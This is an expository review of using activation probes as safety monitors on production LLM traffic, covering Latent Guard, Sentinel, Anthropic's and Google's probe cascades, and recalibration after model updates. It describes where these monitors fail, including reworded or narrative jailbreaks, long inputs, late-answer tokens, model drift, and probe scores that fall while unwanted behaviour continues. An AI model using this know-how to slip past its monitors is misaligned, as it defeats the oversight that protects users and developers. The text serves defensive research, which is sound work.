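A probe becomes a monitor when a developer runs it on live traffic and acts on its scores. Its main attraction is that it adds little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

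Live traffic is harder for a probe than most of the tests in earlier sections, because nearly all requests are harmless, some are hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and developers keep updating the model that the probe reads.

### From token scores to an alarm

A monitor that screens requests can read a single token after the request ends. One that watches answers has to score every new token as the model writes it, then combine the scores. A cheap way to do this is a running average. If *s*ⱼ is the probe's score for token *j*, then

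*E*ⱼ = *α* *s*ⱼ + (1 − *α*) *E*ⱼ₋₁

With *α* = 0.5, the newest token has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The monitor raises an alarm if *E* ever exceeds the threshold. It needs to store only one number between tokens.

Averaging a probe's scores over the whole text works badly on long inputs. Suppose a harmful request of 50 tokens, each scoring 6, sits inside 100,000 tokens of computer code that each score −2. The overall average is −1.996, almost the same as the −2 for the code alone. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is still 6, so a monitor that uses this maximum would catch the request.

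However, taking a maximum creates more chances for a false alarm. If each stretch of harmless text has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless text with a million independent stretches has a 63% chance of causing a false alarm.

A probe's threshold depends on how the developer weighs false alarms against missed attacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

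After an alarm, the system can cut off the answer, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, or pass the conversation to a slower, more accurate classifier. The acceptable response depends on how many alarms are false.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 100 of one million requests are harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of them while flagging 1% of harmless requests. It raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of its alarms are right. If the false-alarm rate were 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would be right. In general, if a share *π* of requests is harmful,

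share of alarms that are right = TPR × *π* / (TPR × *π* + FPR × (1 − *π*))

where TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate.

These two monitors have nearly the same AUROC. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, it is about 0.9975 for the first and about 0.9999 for the second.

A cascade can close much of this gap. The first monitor passes its 10,094 alarms to a second classifier, and nearly 1% of these requests are harmful, compared with 0.01% of the original traffic. If the second classifier has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless requests remain flagged. The drawback, which *Exstill* (2026) mentions in a review of production systems, is that the stronger classifier receives only the traffic flagged by the first monitor, which uses less compute. In this example, the first monitor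 misses five harmful requests that the second classifier never receives.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard on their finding that activations at the request's last token group by harmfulness. At each layer, it compares the activation *h* with the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, then averages over layers:

score = average of [cos(*h*, *μ*₊) − cos(*h*, *μ*₋)]

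The probe flags a request if the score is zero or higher. The means come from only 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered.

Zhao and colleagues tested an activation-based monitor on harmful prompts that the models had failed to refuse. For Qwen2, it detected 75% of the prompts that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify unsafe text, detected 17.8%. Because the test included only harmful prompts, the reported "accuracy" is a detection rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. The comparison would be more informative if both monitors had the same false-alarm rate.

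Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared latent harm monitors with the models' own behaviour on 15 instruct models. Their main test used 2,248 reworded requests. The harmful ones were disguised with slang, persuasion or jailbreak wording, and the harmless ones were made to sound alarming or given the same jailbreak wording. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%.

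| Detector | Median AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, request's last token | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard, template's last token | 0.78 | 44% |
| Linear probe, request's last token | 0.81 | 32% |
| Word-count classifier | 0.75 | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32% |

Latent Guard was nearly perfect on ordinary test prompts, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. When the prompts were reworded, it caught fewer harmful ones than the model refused without any monitor. Changing the threshold would not solve this, because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap.

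The linear probe did better than Latent Guard at the same token, so the activations there contain more information than Latent Guard extracts. The probe and the word-count classifier had 2,000 training examples per class while Latent Guard had 100, but more data barely helped Latent Guard, whose AUROC reached only 0.65 with 2,000. Overall, the probe did no better than a classifier that used a general-purpose text embedding, although it was clearly better on persuasion prompts in all 15 models.

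Moving Latent Guard to the template's last token nearly doubled its detection rate, but there it mostly measures whether the model is about to refuse. Mishra and colleagues tested this with prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that depends only on the prompt cannot predict both models' behaviour on this set, because the two models made opposite choices. They therefore computed

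*Π* = AUROC for model A's refusals + AUROC for model B's refusals − 1

which is 0 for a score that depends only on the prompt. On one test set, Latent Guard's *Π* was 0.04 at the request's last token and 0.23 at the template's last token. The probability that the model would begin with a refusal word gave 0.45.

A monitor that tracks refusal is least useful for harmful requests that the model is fully willing to answer, which are the ones that matter most. It can still catch cases in which the model almost refused. Part of the apparent gain also came from counting refusals by searching for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently.

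### Sentinel

Sentinel, which Weng and colleagues built from their measurements of attention and MLP updates, uses both kinds of signal. Its recognition score *P* averages the outputs of harmfulness probes on selected attention layers, after standardising each one. Its decision score *D* averages the refusal writing score over selected MLP layers:

*P* = average of (*s*ₗ − *μ*ₗ) / *σ*ₗ, *D* = average of RWSₗ

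High *P* and low *D* on a harmful request suggest that the model represents the request as harmful but is not about to refuse it. Some jailbreak prompts scored low on both, so a monitor that relied on *P* would miss them too. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused tended to score higher on both than those they answered.

Sentinel acts before the model writes its answer. A classifier uses the layer-by-layer values behind *P* and *D* to predict whether the request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. Sentinel then adds a reminder to be safe, a reminder to be helpful, both, or neither. The table gives average results for eight models.

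| Method | Successful jailbreaks | Ordinary harmless requests refused | Harmless requests refused before, refused again |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| Safety reminder on every request | 30.5% | 2.9% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness reminder on every request | 68.2% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.6% | 1.1% | 92.5% |
| Sentinel, *P* only | 39.9% | 0.0% | 74.3% |
| Sentinel, *D* only | 37.2% | 0.3% | 67.5% |
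| Sentinel, both | 35.2% | 0.1% | 55.7% |

Using both scores worked better than using either alone, on both jailbreaks and mistaken refusals. The rates without a reminder are high because Weng and colleagues selected jailbreaks that had already succeeded and harmless requests that the models had already refused. The figures therefore measure how many known failures Sentinel corrects, not how often models fail in normal use.

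Llama Guard 3 is also at a disadvantage in the last column, since it can block a request but cannot make a model answer one. It stopped more jailbreaks than Sentinel. Weng and colleagues held out whole requests when testing Sentinel, but not whole types of jailbreak, so its performance on a new type is uncertain.

The middle column may matter most for a deployed system. Adding a safety reminder to every request would cause about 29,000 mistaken refusals per million ordinary requests, while Sentinel would cause about 1,300.

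### Anthropic's probe and classifier cascade

Anthropic built a cascade to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations from all layers throughout each exchange. If its score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too. The final score is

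*z* = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Training a probe to watch an unfinished answer raises a difficulty with labels. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless words, but only one may turn harmful. If every token inherits the label of its whole exchange, training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's training loss by

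*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*ₖ)

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score at token *t* and the sum runs over all positions. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless have little weight, so it can score the opening as harmless without much penalty. A confident false alarm has a large weight. Both changes improved the probe, and so did using every layer.

The probe did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to defeat Anthropic's safeguards. It flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which matters less in a first stage. The external classifiers' scores correlated more with each other than with the probe's, so combining the probe with one of those classifiers removed more errors.

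Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on production traffic throughout December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. It used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange. Even a refusal rate this low does not guarantee that most refusals are correct. At that rate, the system would refuse 500 of every million requests. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system caught 95 of them, at most 19% of the refusals would be correct.

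The evidence that the newer system protects better is less certain than the evidence that it uses less computation. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation. At the earlier rate, they would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. People who try to evade a monitor can defeat some of any developer's safeguards, so a probe should not be the only one.

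### Google DeepMind and long inputs

Kramár and colleagues developed probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most probes on short prompts and tested them on longer and different ones, including harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini.

| Error | Linear probe, average over text | Linear probe, running average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
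|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, long prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.69% | 11.37% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.13% | 1.73% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 63.32% | 5.41% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| False alarms, harmless security talk over several turns | 8.20% | 75.41% | 11.48% | 19.67% |

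The ordinary linear probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts, as expected from the averaging example. The running-average probe caught almost all of them but flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts and three quarters of the harmless security conversations. Anthropic also uses a running average, but it trains its probe differently and adds a second stage, so its probe may not have the same problem.

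The selected probe is nonlinear because a small neural network first transforms each activation. The probe then computes weighted averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest. An attention-based probe trained directly on long prompts also worked, missing 1.34% of long attacks, but training it took 22 times the resources.

A false-alarm rate of 0.7% is still too high for automatic refusals when attacks are rare. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade that uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high and sends the remaining prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. They estimated that such a cascade costs roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. If the prompts sent to Flash were of average length, the cost would be about a twelfth,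 so those prompts may have been shorter, or the two figures may describe different settings.

Even the best methods missed many attacks of unfamiliar kinds. When another model rewrote attacks as narratives, the selected probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The study covers only cyberattacks in inputs, so it does not show how well these probes would monitor answers.

### Monitoring later parts of an answer

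A monitor that reads answers may have a weaker signal as the answer gets longer. In a paper for the NDSS security symposium, Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that activations for safe and harmful answers become harder to separate as generation proceeds. They argue that this forces models to decide early whether to comply and leaves them less able to notice harm that develops later.

The decline could also come from the text itself. A harmful set of instructions can contain many ordinary sentences, and the activations at their tokens may mostly reflect the current sentence. Comparing safe and harmful answers that contain the same sentence at the same position would help separate the two explanations. Anthropic's results show that answers can still be monitored despite the decline, since its probe can use all the tokens up to the current one and raise an alarm at any point.

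Zhang and colleagues' remedy, DeepAlign, steers the activations halfway through the answer to increase the separation. It reduced the success rates of nine kinds of jailbreak to low or near-zero levels, while performance on standard tasks fell by less than 1%. Without such steering, a single AUROC for the whole answer could hide a monitor's weak detection near the end, so developers should measure errors separately for early and late tokens.

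### Rechecking a monitor after the model changes

Updating a model can make a monitor miss more harmful requests without much change in AUROC. Shire and Kim kept a probe and its threshold fixed while replacing Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 with v0.2. AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, but the share of harmful prompts flagged fell from 74% to 37%. False alarms fell by more than 90%, so an operator who tracked only false alarms would have thought the monitor had improved.

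**Token position.** Harmless fine-tuning can weaken the signal at the template's last token but leave it nearly intact at the request's last token. An update can also change the template itself. The new model received differently formatted input in three of the nine updates in the second part of Shire and Kim's study, in one case because its template added a default system message. After an update, developers should confirm which token the probe reads, then compare the signal there with the signal at other positions.

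Labelled harmful and harmless prompts can be used to test whether a probe trained before a model update still separates the two classes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) finds that most frozen probes still work after the model's weights are stored at lower precision, but that fine-tuning with a small number of trainable weights often makes them unreliable. The signal usually survives but no longer lines up with the old probe, so refitting the probe can recover it.

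Developers especially need to check a model's answers if they have trained it to lower the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

If the probe's ranking of prompts has held, the developer can reset its threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the new model. In nine tests, mostly of base models replaced by their instruct versions, Shire and Kim's reset brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target without new labels.

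They also tested a quick check that uses only the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the harmless scores before and after the update. With *T* for the old threshold and *Q*(*t*) for the share of a standard bell curve above *t*, the estimated change in the false-alarm rate is

ratio = *Q*((*T* − *μ*₁) / *σ*₁) / *Q*((*T* − *μ*₀) / *σ*₀)

If the old threshold had a false-alarm rate of 1% and the mean score rises by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to about 3.4%. Across many layers, a check based on this calculation detected 92% of the cases in which false alarms had at least doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. A rule based on AUROC detected only 2% of those cases.

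Resetting the threshold restores the false-alarm rate only for traffic that resembles the stored prompts, and it may not restore the old detection rate. Developers have to run labelled harmful prompts through the updated model at the new threshold to measure its detection rate.
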